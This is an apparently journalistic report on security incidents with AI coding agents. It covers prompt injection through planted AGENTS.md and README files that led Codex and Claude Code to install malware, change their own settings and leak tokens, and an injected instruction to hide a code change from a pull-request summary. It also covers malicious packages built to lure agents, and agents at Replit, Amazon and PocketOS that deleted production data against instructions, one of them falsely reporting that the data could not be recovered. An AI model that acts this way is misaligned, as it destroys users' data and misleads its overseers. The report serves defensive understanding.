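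### An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, reported an attack that may have required only a web page, whereas Miasma required write access to a repository. The company's software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

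The file was written for OpenAI's Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that its length and dull tone helped it succeed, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Nobody knows how the file got into the customer's Downloads folder. The researchers assume that a browser saved it there without a click, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. BleepingComputer confirmed that a demonstration page could deliver a harmless file this way.

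Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, researchers at Forever Security, then tested the attacker's file on Codex. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package named in the file before starting on the user's task. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions would also run the attacker's command, even in other projects. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the malware. The researchers ran the real malware only once, on an isolated virtual machine.

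Weizman and Samet wrote a new file for Anthropic's Claude Code, with instructions to save a setting that would send its requests through what appeared to be a company's internal server but was actually the researchers' own. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account without running any code on the user's machine. Claude followed the instructions about 50% of the time. The researchers could also use the server to impersonate the model and send commands back, which got code to run within the same session in about a fifth of the tests.

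A fair comparison of Claude Code and Codex would need the same attack on both agents. These rates come from two different files, one written by an attacker to install malware and the other by researchers to steal a login token, so they can't show how much safer Claude Code is. Weizman and Samet did find Claude much harder to fool. Press accounts disagree about what the Claude figure measures. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier dans vos téléchargements* applies the 50% to the whole attack, including the commands sent back by the server, while Help Net Security applies it to the change of settings.

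The attack also requires someone to start an agent in Downloads. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. About half of Forever Security's customers start agents in Downloads at least occasionally, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started from that folder. These companies already pay to have their agents monitored, so the habit may be more or less common elsewhere.

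### Is the agent working as designed?

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page.

*Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA gave OpenAI's Codex a small project that depended on a malicious software library. The library wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its pull request summary. OpenAI concluded that this added no significant risk beyond that of the malicious library. NVIDIA describes agents' trust in instruction files as "by design" but recommends protecting the files from unexpected changes.

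OpenAI's argument is fairly strong in that case, because the library was already part of the program and could have delayed it without Codex's help. But the instruction file made the damage harder to undo, because removing the library would have left the delay in the project's own code. It also led to a pull request whose summary concealed the change.

The argument does not cover the Downloads attack, where the attacker may have had no code running on the machine. A text file was enough because the agent, again a confused deputy, could install software and change settings on the user's behalf.

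Even if the agent works as designed, the design may be unsound, because it treats a file's location as evidence that the user approves of its contents. That assumption is reasonable in a project whose developers wrote or reviewed the file, but poor in the Downloads folder, a newly copied repository or, as GitInject showed, an unmerged pull request.

Vendors have already changed parts of this design. Anthropic released three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files, according to The Hacker News. Phishing also offers a precedent for further changes, since browser makers responded to it by warning users about known malicious sites. Windows and macOS generally mark files downloaded by a browser, so an agent could check for that mark and ask the user before following a downloaded instruction file.

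A more direct protection would be to stop agents from changing their own security settings. Both of Forever Security's attacks depended on such a change. The software around the model could require a person to confirm the change, even if the request had fooled the model. Claude Code normally asks for approval, but Help Net Security does not report whether anyone gave it in the successful tests. A confirmation would help only if it clearly showed that the agent was about to send its traffic to a different server.

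Stricter rules for instruction files would not cover the other text an agent reads. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute published an attack that used a README, a file that describes a project and doesn't trigger a trust prompt. The Hacker News reports that they asked Claude Code and Codex to test the project's security. The README recommended a security script, the agents ran it, and the script started the attackers' program. The same text worked on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For the test, the researchers had switched on modes that let the agents approve commands on their own.

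The vendors have a better case here that no simple patch exists, because an agent can't examine a project without reading what its authors wrote. Milanov and Khlaaf argue that users have to change how they work. A developer who wants an agent to inspect a stranger's code can run it on an isolated machine with no credentials and no access to other projects, so that a malicious script can steal or damage little.

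## A flaw blamed on AI that exposed Snowflake's build pipeline

An agent can also endanger a project without being hijacked or tampered with, if people merge flawed code it wrote. For five days in June 2026, a flaw in a public repository of Snowflake, a cloud data company, let anyone who opened an issue run commands in the company's build pipeline. On 17 August, the security company Wiz blamed the flaw on GitHub's Copilot Autofix. Wiz withdrew that claim within about eight hours, and the public record points to a Snowflake engineer.

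### How an issue title became a command

The repository contains Snowflake's connector for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Whenever someone opened an issue, one of the repository's workflows created a matching ticket in Jira, which Snowflake uses to track internal work. A pull request called "Update jira workflows" rewrote this workflow and another that closed tickets. Its stated purpose was to remove some outdated components and send requests to Jira directly.

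The old workflow handled issue titles safely. It stored the title in a variable, and a separate tool read the variable and built the message for Jira, so the title was never part of a command. In the new version, GitHub inserted the title directly into the script. The script included steps to neutralise quotation marks, but Wiz (2026) explains that these came too late because GitHub inserts the title before the script starts. A title with a quotation mark in the right place could end the quoted text early, and the machine would run what followed as a command. The clean-up steps could have made the change look careful to a reviewer who didn't know they ran too late.

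The attack on Cline also began with an issue title, but that attacker had to get a model to follow it. Snowflake's workflow involved no model, so this was the older kind of injection, like SQL injection. The previous version of the workflow had prevented it.

Wiz also describes a condition in the workflow that "appeared protective". The condition compared a pull request's author with the name of one bot, but an issue has no pull request attached, so the workflow ran for everyone. Even if the condition had worked, it would have excluded only that bot, so it was probably never meant to keep attackers out.

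GitHub's security scanner analysed the final version of the pull request, including the vulnerable file, but did not flag the injection, even though GitHub had published guidance against this pattern in July 2025. The open-source workflow checker zizmor does flag the line. Snowflake merged the pull request on 18 June. It is unclear from Wiz's post who approved it or whether that person examined the file.

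### What Wiz's agent reached

Wiz's Red Agent, an AI system that looks for security flaws, found the workflow on 23 June while scanning Snowflake's repositories under the company's programme for outside researchers. Its first attempt caused a syntax error, but the second worked, and the pipeline sent back a Jira access token. The token belonged to a quality-assurance account and gave read access to projects on engineering, security compliance and bug bounties. The bug bounty projects could be especially useful to an attacker because they may describe flaws that Snowflake has not yet fixed.

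Wiz says all this happened "without human intervention" and the agent corrected its own mistake. The same post also says "we crafted an issue title" and refers to "our first attempt". That may only be loose wording about Wiz's own tool, but no independent evidence supports the claim of full autonomy. The break-in is better supported, since Snowflake accepted the report and restored the safe version of the workflow the same day.

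Snowflake replaced the token on 24 June. According to Wiz, the audit logs showed no other intruder, and every unusual query came from Wiz's testing addresses. Snowflake also said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* points out that neither the logs nor the token's permissions are public. Repairing the workflow would not have disabled a token that someone had already stolen, so the logs need to cover the day before the replacement as well as the five days Wiz mentions.

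### How Copilot got the blame

When Snowflake merged the pull request, it combined ("squashed") the commits into one. The combined commit listed everyone who had contributed to any part of the pull request, including "Copilot Autofix powered by AI". Wiz took this as evidence that Copilot had written the flaw.

Readers who checked the separate commits disagreed. The commenter vultour pointed out that Copilot appeared on only one of them, and Wiz's author accepted the correction. The Next Web reports that The Hacker News reached the same conclusion. The unsafe code came from a commit dated 25 August 2025, which GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer, and Copilot's commit changed a different file. The engineer's commit had been in the pull request for almost ten months.

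Copilot Autofix suggests repairs for problems that a code scan has found, and developers can dismiss, edit or commit them, according to GitHub's *Found means fixed*. In this pull request, its documented contribution was to repair the workflow that closed tickets. No one has shown that this repair exposed anything. It might have led reviewers to think the scanner had dealt with the security problems in both files, but there is no testimony from Snowflake's reviewers on that.

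The history still has gaps. vultour noticed that the final change removes the old safe variables, but none of the separate commits shows that removal. The engineer could also have used an AI tool without recording it. Git credited kody-w with 338 lines that Claude Code had written. Wiz now calls it "unclear" whether AI helped with the change, while GitHub says, after an internal review, that a person wrote the code. GitHub is in a good position to know what Copilot Autofix did, but it may have no record of another company's tool running on the engineer's computer.

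The two companies also disagree about whether Copilot checked the code. Wiz says Copilot examined the change and passed it, while GitHub says Copilot Autofix never reviewed it. These claims could both be true if they concern different products, though The Next Web writes that they "cannot both be true". Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, says in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* that Copilot scanned the lines through GitHub Advanced Security, GitHub's package of scanning tools. If that is all Wiz means, the scanner missed the flaw and raised no alert, so Copilot Autofix had nothing to repair. That is different from an AI reviewer approving the change. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, since Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub.

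The missed flaw matters for GitHub's newer product, Agentic Autofix, which can work through an organisation's old security alerts and propose fixes as pull requests. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), Marcelo Oliveira, a vice-president at GitHub, says that the agent reruns GitHub's detection tools and the project's own tests to confirm that each fix works. These checks can catch a failed repair or a new flaw that the tools recognise, but they would not catch an injection like Snowflake's if the scanner missed it again.

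Oliveira says GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, while customers decide what to merge. That division is reasonable for a bad suggestion, but it does little to settle who is responsible for a flaw that a customer's employee wrote and GitHub's scanner missed.

### Packages written for agents to choose

In the PromptMink campaign, attackers published malicious packages that coding agents might add to a project on their own. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a commit of 28 February 2026 to openpaw-graveyard, a program that trades cryptocurrency automatically. The commit listed Claude Opus as a co-author and added a toolkit for the Solana blockchain. The toolkit contained no malware, but it depended on a second package, @validate-sdk/v2, which was presented as a data validation tool but stole secrets from the computer it ran on. For a trading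 program, these can include crypto wallet credentials.

Pezo works for ReversingLabs, which sells software for detecting malicious packages. He calls the two layers "bait" and "payload". Keeping them separate helped the attackers recover whenever someone detected the malware. In October 2025, they republished an earlier payload under a new name the same day npm removed it, then updated the bait to use the new package. The bait stayed on npm and kept whatever reputation it had built up. Its first version was clean, so a developer who inspected it then would have found nothing wrong.

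Over seven months, ReversingLabs counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages. Some later payloads copied entire projects and gave the attackers remote access through SSH. Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, because of similarities in its servers, targets and methods.

To prepare such a package, an attacker can start with a task programmers are likely to give an agent, such as launching a new crypto token. The attacker writes a package that performs the task, along with documentation that closely matches the likely request. Pezo points out that the attacker can then test the lure by giving the task to the same model the agent uses and rewriting the documentation until the model picks the package. A scammer who targets human developers can't test a lure on them this way. The documentation needs no instructions to the agent, so a prompt injection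 filter may not flag it.

Pezo infers that the attackers were targeting agents. He bases this on the number of packages and on README files that promoted how well each one did its job. He also gives two examples of agents that were apparently fooled: openpaw-graveyard and a bot called Zora, which wrote on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, that the Solana toolkit had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency. These examples make the inference plausible, but two cases aren't enough to support Pezo's further claim that the packages fooled agents more often than people.

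The evidence for Claude's role in the openpaw-graveyard commit is a co-author line, the same kind of evidence that misled Wiz. The line is somewhat stronger evidence here because Pezo found it on the commit that added the package, but the developer may have chosen the toolkit and just asked Claude to install it. Zora's comment is better evidence that an agent made the choice, although it is only the bot's own account.

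Attackers can also get package names from the models. When a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the name is useful to an attacker only if the model is likely to repeat it. The attacker can ask the same programming question many times, note which invented names recur, and publish malware under one of them. An agent that tries to install that package then gets the malware instead of an error, so checking that the package exists no longer gives any protection.

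ReversingLabs recommends connecting coding agents to its own database of package scans. This would help against packages already identified as malicious, but PromptMink's operators replaced theirs quickly. A team could also require a person to approve each new package before an agent installs it. That person would have to check what else the package installs, since PromptMink's bait looked harmless by itself. Pinning the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, would keep a clean package from bringing in malware through a later update.

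### How often AI-written code has flaws

There is no good evidence that an AI tool wrote the flaw in the Snowflake case, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI tools write dangerous code. Several organisations have tried to measure how often they do, but few of their figures include a comparison with people.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, reported in 2026 that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the baseline rate, according to SC Media's *Wiz agent finds Snowflake repo flaw in code co-authored by GitHub Copilot*. The difference may not all be due to Claude. People who use it may be less experienced, or may work more often on new projects that need more keys because they connect to many outside services. A person may also have pasted in the secret before Claude made the commit. But if the baseline includes AI-written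 commits with no co-author line, the real difference between AI and human commits could be larger than reported.

DryRun, which sells automated security reviews, found at least one flaw in 26 of 30 pull requests written by AI. The sample is small, but the true rate under the same conditions is probably between 69% and 96%. That is high, but showing that agents write less secure code than people would require the same test on human pull requests. The rate also counts a pull request with one minor flaw the same as one that exposes a customer database. Larger pull requests have more chances to contain a flaw, so the rate also depends on the size of the tasks.

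Veracode, another security vendor, publishes the share of set coding tasks on which each model's code passes a security test. Every model gets the same tasks, so these pass rates are useful for comparing models. Like DryRun's figure, they don't show how models compare with people unless people also attempt the tasks. Short exercises also leave out much of what went wrong at Snowflake, where the danger came from replacing existing safe code.

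Georgia Tech, which does not sell a scanner, counts vulnerabilities that its researchers trace to AI tools. The count is more realistic than a test on set tasks because it covers flaws in real software, but it does not measure how often AI-written code is vulnerable. It would tend to rise as AI wrote more code, even if that code were becoming safer. Tracing flaws to AI is also difficult. A squashed commit can make a person's mistake look like an AI tool's, as it did at Snowflake. If a commit lacks a co-author line, researchers may not be able to tell that an AI tool made the mistake. A count based on public vulnerability catalogues would also miss flaws like Snowflake's, which never received an entry because it affected the repository's automation and not any released version of the connector.

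Oliveira told Help Net Security that GitHub's customers fixed old security alerts with Autofix at four times the rate of people working without it. The figure comes from the vendor and measures flaws removed, not new ones introduced. He also said he would judge a codebase by whether it carries fewer high-risk vulnerabilities over time and whether fewer new ones reach production. To apply that test to AI, a company could give similar tasks to agents and to people, put all the code through the same checks, and count the serious flaws that remain. The experiments that Jha and colleagues cite come closest to this comparison, but they tested people working with an assistant, while many agents now write the whole change.

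## Agents that damaged production systems: Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

An agent with access to production can do harm immediately by running a command, whereas a flaw in new code does no harm until someone deploys it, and a reviewer or a test may catch it first. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, agents reportedly did such harm with no attacker involved. Replit's agent and an agent at PocketOS, a small software company, each deleted a live database. Neither was deploying code at the time, so carefully reviewing every pull request would not have stopped them. Amazon's agent Kiro reportedly deleted the environment a cloud service was running in. A faulty deployment caused one of the outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, but AI's part in those outages is disputed.

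### Replit and the code freeze

Replit hosts software and offers an AI agent that builds it from a user's instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run online software businesses, was testing the agent and posting about it on X. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a university blog, he had spent nine days having the agent build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

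A code freeze is a period in which a team makes no changes to its software. Teams can enforce one by blocking merges and deployments, but Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent, since none of the accounts mentions a lock. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising a "planning/chat-only mode", which suggests that users could not talk to the agent while preventing it from acting.

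The agent could also reach the live database while doing development work. Lemkin had built the whole app on Replit and used its built-in database, so the agent's access apparently came with the service. In a post that NDTV reproduces, Masad wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. That weekend Replit began automatically separating development and production databases. Separating them protects data better than a freeze, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

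The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not help. He found that the rollback did work, according to posts copied by LatestLY. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes "any database changes". The deletion did little lasting damage, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

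Most of the details come from Lemkin. Masad confirmed the deletion, offered a refund and promised a post-mortem. Lemkin also accused the agent of hiding bugs with fake data and reports. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) repeats the accusation in its headline, but it seems to rest on Lemkin's word.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers their spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two mainland China regions. The Financial Times first reported Kiro's part in the outage two months later, citing four people familiar with the matter.

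According to GeekWire, those people said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours. The original task is unclear. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper only that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the result "small but entirely foreseeable". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* cites the same sources as saying that the agent had the same permissions as human staff, and that its work did not go through the approval that a colleague's normally would.

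Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" in a rebuttal published on 20 February 2026. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected". In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Amazon said the outage affected no other service and led to no customer inquiries. It also said it now required peer review for production access.

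Amazon and the newspaper disagree less than their tone suggests. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, so it hasn't directly contradicted the figure of 13 hours. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

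Both explanations of the December outage can be true because they describe different parts of the same sequence of events. An engineer's role had permission to delete the environment, and Kiro, working with that role, chose to delete it without needing anyone else's approval. A narrower role or a different choice by Kiro would have prevented the deletion, and a second person might have rejected it. Amazon's explanation concerns the role, while the newspaper's sources focused on Kiro's choice and the lack of a second approval. Amazon now requires peer review, so it evidently thought the role was not the only thing to fix.

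Amazon's stronger claim, that AI was not the cause, is harder to accept. The company argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A person with that role could have deleted the environment, but might not have done so. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) reports that Amazon called the agent's involvement "coincidental" and said its AI tools were no more prone to mistakes than people. To support that comparison, Amazon would need to show how often engineers and agents with similar access make destructive changes.

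Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless a user changes that setting. Either the engineer approved the deletion, perhaps without understanding it, or someone had changed the setting. A changed setting fits the phrase "without intervention" better, but Amazon has not said which happened.

The new rule is also vague. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague must review each change, the rule would have applied to what Kiro reportedly did, but if the review covers only the decision to grant access, an approved agent could still delete the wrong thing. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

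Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro's reputation, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but has not published it, so outsiders can't settle the remaining questions.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder described what happened on Friday 24 April 2026 in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). He was using the code editor Cursor, whose agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent encountered a credential that did not match and, without asking, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

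The agent needed an access token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete data. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API, the interface that programs use, did not require confirmation.

Railway confirmed the main events. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the token had the widest access Railway offers, covering everything in the account. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's web dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately.

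PocketOS appeared to have lost its backups as well. According to Crane, Railway kept volume backups in the same volume as the data, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

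The data was recovered within a week. Abdelwahab says the customer got all of it back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer sets up any backups, though Abdelwahab does not say explicitly that the data came from there. He says the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so the common summary that an agent wiped out a company's database and its backups describes what he could see that weekend, not the final outcome. The recovery came too late to prevent the disruption to the rental companies that Saturday.

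Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit what a token could do and that every token was "effectively root", with complete control. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, but admits that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains, and Abdelwahab describes only limits on where a token works, except in a separate system for outside apps. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live product, even a narrower token might have been able to delete its database.

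Railway's post also advertises the company's own connector for AI agents, which uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, since an agent can still misuse any tool it has on any project it can reach. But the connector would at least leave no powerful token in a file for an agent to find.

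### What the agents said afterwards

Lemkin and Crane asked their agents for an explanation, and the answers made headlines. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". In what Crane calls a confession, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the safety rules it had broken.

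Such answers are poor evidence of why an agent acted. The model writes them afterwards in response to an upset user, and it may produce a plausible story whether or not it matches what led to the command. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, which Lemkin could check. It also said it had destroyed "months of work", although he had been building the app for nine days. The agent at PocketOS confessed to breaking a rule against destructive Git commands, but it had sent its command to Railway, which the rule's wording doesn't cover. The request itself is much better evidence, and Crane and Railway both published it.

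The confession does support one of Crane's points. He says the rules quoted in it match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules, so the agent had them and deleted the volume anyway. Lemkin's freeze failed in much the same way. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which Cursor's agent kept running commands after a user told it not to run anything, which a Cursor employee attributed to a bug. A written rule may make a harmful command less likely, but the software that receives the command doesn't check it against the rule.

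### Inherited credentials

None of the three agents seems to have had credentials chosen for its task:

| | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build a front end for a contacts database | Resolve an unspecified issue | Routine work in staging |
| Where the access came from | The hosting service | An engineer's role | A token in an unrelated file |
| Missing check | Separate development and production databases | A second person's approval | Confirmation or delay before deletion |
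| Recovery | Rollback | After 13 hours, by the Financial Times's account | Railway restored the data within a week |
| Evidence | Lemkin's posts; Replit confirmed the deletion | Anonymous sources; Amazon disputes the cause | Crane and Railway agree on the main events |

PocketOS's case is the most troubling because nobody gave the agent the token. When teams decide what an agent may do, they usually consider the credentials they give it but not others it might find on the machine. Crane's agent had a task in staging, but the token gave it access to everything in the company's Railway account.

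Excess permissions can go unnoticed for years when people do the work, because an engineer with a broad role normally uses only a small part of it, partly from habit and partly from knowing which systems matter. Abdelwahab argues that agents often lack this sense of what a command will affect. He writes that a person knows staging and production are different even when the API treats them the same. The accident happened on his own company's platform, so he has a reason to stress the agent's shortcomings, but the agent's guess about staging fits his description.

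Narrower credentials don't prevent every accident of this kind. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation couldn't tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the live system, including years of course data. The job required deleting things, so an account with only the permissions it needed could probably still have erased the live system. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent both make and carry out the changes, which removed the step where he would have checked them.

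### Actions that nobody can undo

The length of each disruption depended more on what the owner could reverse than on what the agent did. Lemkin had a working rollback, though the agent told him he didn't. Grigorev needed help from AWS support. Crane could not undo the damage himself and had to wait for Railway to recover the data.

No one can step in while an agent carries out a nine-second deletion, so any protection has to come before the command takes effect or allow someone to reverse it later. Companies design APIs without confirmation steps partly because the programs that use them often can't stop to answer a question. Railway's API had worked the same way for build pipelines and deployment scripts, but a person had normally written those commands in advance, whereas an agent decides on its commands as it works.

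Railway's notice *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) says that volumes deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours, as those deleted through the dashboard already could. The company has also delayed the deletion of the volumes' backups. With these changes, PocketOS's service would still have gone down, but Crane could have restored the data himself on Friday afternoon. The loss could still be permanent if an agent deleted a rarely used archive and nobody noticed within two days.

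Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all got their data back, which may make recovery seem more likely than it is. All three wrote publicly about what had happened, and two of them had the attention of the company that could help. Nobody knows how many less prominent users have permanently lost data because of an agent.

### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

On 5 March 2026, a roughly six-hour failure on Amazon's shopping site kept customers from checking out or seeing their account details and product prices. Amazon attributed it to an erroneous code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times counted four severe incidents on the site in a single week.

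Amazon discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. An internal document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference beforehand. The newspaper saw both versions, and Nolan writes that CNBC also reported the deletion. Whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment, and the documents as reported don't show which.

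Amazon responded with a second public rebuttal on 11 March, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). The company said that the outages were unrelated to one another, that AWS was not involved and that none involved AI-written code. In one outage, however, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

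Amazon nevertheless described the cause of that incident as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. As with Kiro, this explains why the damage was so wide but only partly explains why it happened, since Amazon also said that the engineer made the error by following an AI tool's advice.

The rebuttal and the deleted reference could both be accurate. The document covered several months of AI-assisted changes, while Amazon's statement covers recent outages, and its firmest denial is about AI-written code. A change made on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted even if a person wrote every line. Amazon has not said which outage involved such advice, so the public can't tell whether AI had any part in the six-hour one.

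Accounts of the new review rules also differ. Tom's Hardware, citing a reported email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes before deployment. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. According to internal documents described in The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, the company began a temporary reset covering about 335 of its most important retail systems, to add "controlled friction" to changes. If those restrictions apply to everyone who changes these systems, with or without AI, they are consistent with Amazon's denial. Amazon confirms only that it fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

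Unlike the three deletions, the wiki incident involved a person between the AI tool and the live system. The engineer could have rejected the tool's advice but followed it. Amazon is encouraging its developers to rely on these tools more and wants 80% of them to use the tools at least once a week, according to the sources TechRadar cites. One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing the code. That is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, requiring human approval may do little to ensure that anyone checks the code.

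## How often agents' pull requests are merged without human review

Outsiders can't check the Amazon engineer's impression that colleagues had stopped reviewing code. Public projects are easier to study because GitHub records who commented on a pull request, who approved it and when someone merged it. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) used these records in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* to examine 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025. All came from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), which excludes most personal and abandoned projects.

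The data came from two existing collections. AIDev supplied 21,855 pull requests by six agents: OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Google's Jules. MOSAIC-3M supplied 2,570 pull requests by the same agents except Cursor, and 2,574 by people.

The study mainly covers pull requests that change both application code and deployment files, such as workflow files or server settings. These made up about 4.5% of agents' pull requests in each collection. To find out what difference the deployment files made, Soualhi and Suleiman tried to pair each of these pull requests with one that changed only application code. The two had to come from the same agent, change a similar number of application files in a similar part of a project, use related programming languages, and match on whether they included tests. About 30% of the pull requests had no suitable partner, mostly because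 they were too large.

### What the study counts as uninspected

Among the matched pull requests that changed both kinds of file, 43.1% in AIDev and 56.2% in MOSAIC-3M had no recorded inspection before the merge. The median time from opening to merging for these was 26 minutes in AIDev and just under 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M, compared with about 50 hours in AIDev and 16 hours in MOSAIC-3M when someone reviewed the change.

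An uninspected merge here means one with no comment and no formal review from any person other than the author. Comments from bots don't count. Some pull requests received ordinary comments but no formal review, so the two percentages in each row do not add up to 100%:

| Matched group | Formal review | No review or comment |
|---|---|---|
| People, application code only (MOSAIC-3M) | 72.2% | 21.5% |
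| People, code and deployment files (MOSAIC-3M) | 73.4% | 19.0% |
| Agents, application code only (MOSAIC-3M) | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Agents, code and deployment files (MOSAIC-3M) | 36.2% | 56.2% |
| Agents, application code only (AIDev) | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Agents, code and deployment files (AIDev) | 53.1% | 43.1% |

This definition misses some human review. A maintainer may read every line and merge the change without commenting, or discuss it with a colleague outside GitHub. The developer who ran the agent may also have checked its work. If the agent opened the pull request from that developer's account, the developer counts as the author, and the study excludes authors' comments on their own pull requests.

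In AIDev, uninspected merges were somewhat less common when an agent also changed deployment files, but in MOSAIC-3M they were more common. The MOSAIC-3M result rests on 80 pairs and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the study doesn't establish that deployment files make maintainers less likely to check an agent's work. The difference between agents and people in MOSAIC-3M is clearer, with agents' changes going uninspected about two to three times as often. However, Soualhi and Suleiman did not pair agents' pull requests with people's, so the difference may partly reflect different kinds of work.

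The study's figure for delay has similar problems. In AIDev, the median pull request with deployment files took 16.6 hours to merge, compared with 3.5 hours for those without. The paper's abstract reports this difference as a 13-hour penalty. Within pairs, the median difference was only about 50 minutes, and there was no significant delay in MOSAIC-3M.

AIDev also has little usable data on Claude Code. The study had to drop 5,004 of Claude Code's pull requests, or 94.5%, because AIDev lacked their lists of changed files. Soualhi and Suleiman attribute the missing lists to a GitHub limit on very large pull requests. That seems unlikely, since the study lost almost none of the other agents' pull requests, and especially since MOSAIC-3M has usable records for 903 of Claude Code's.

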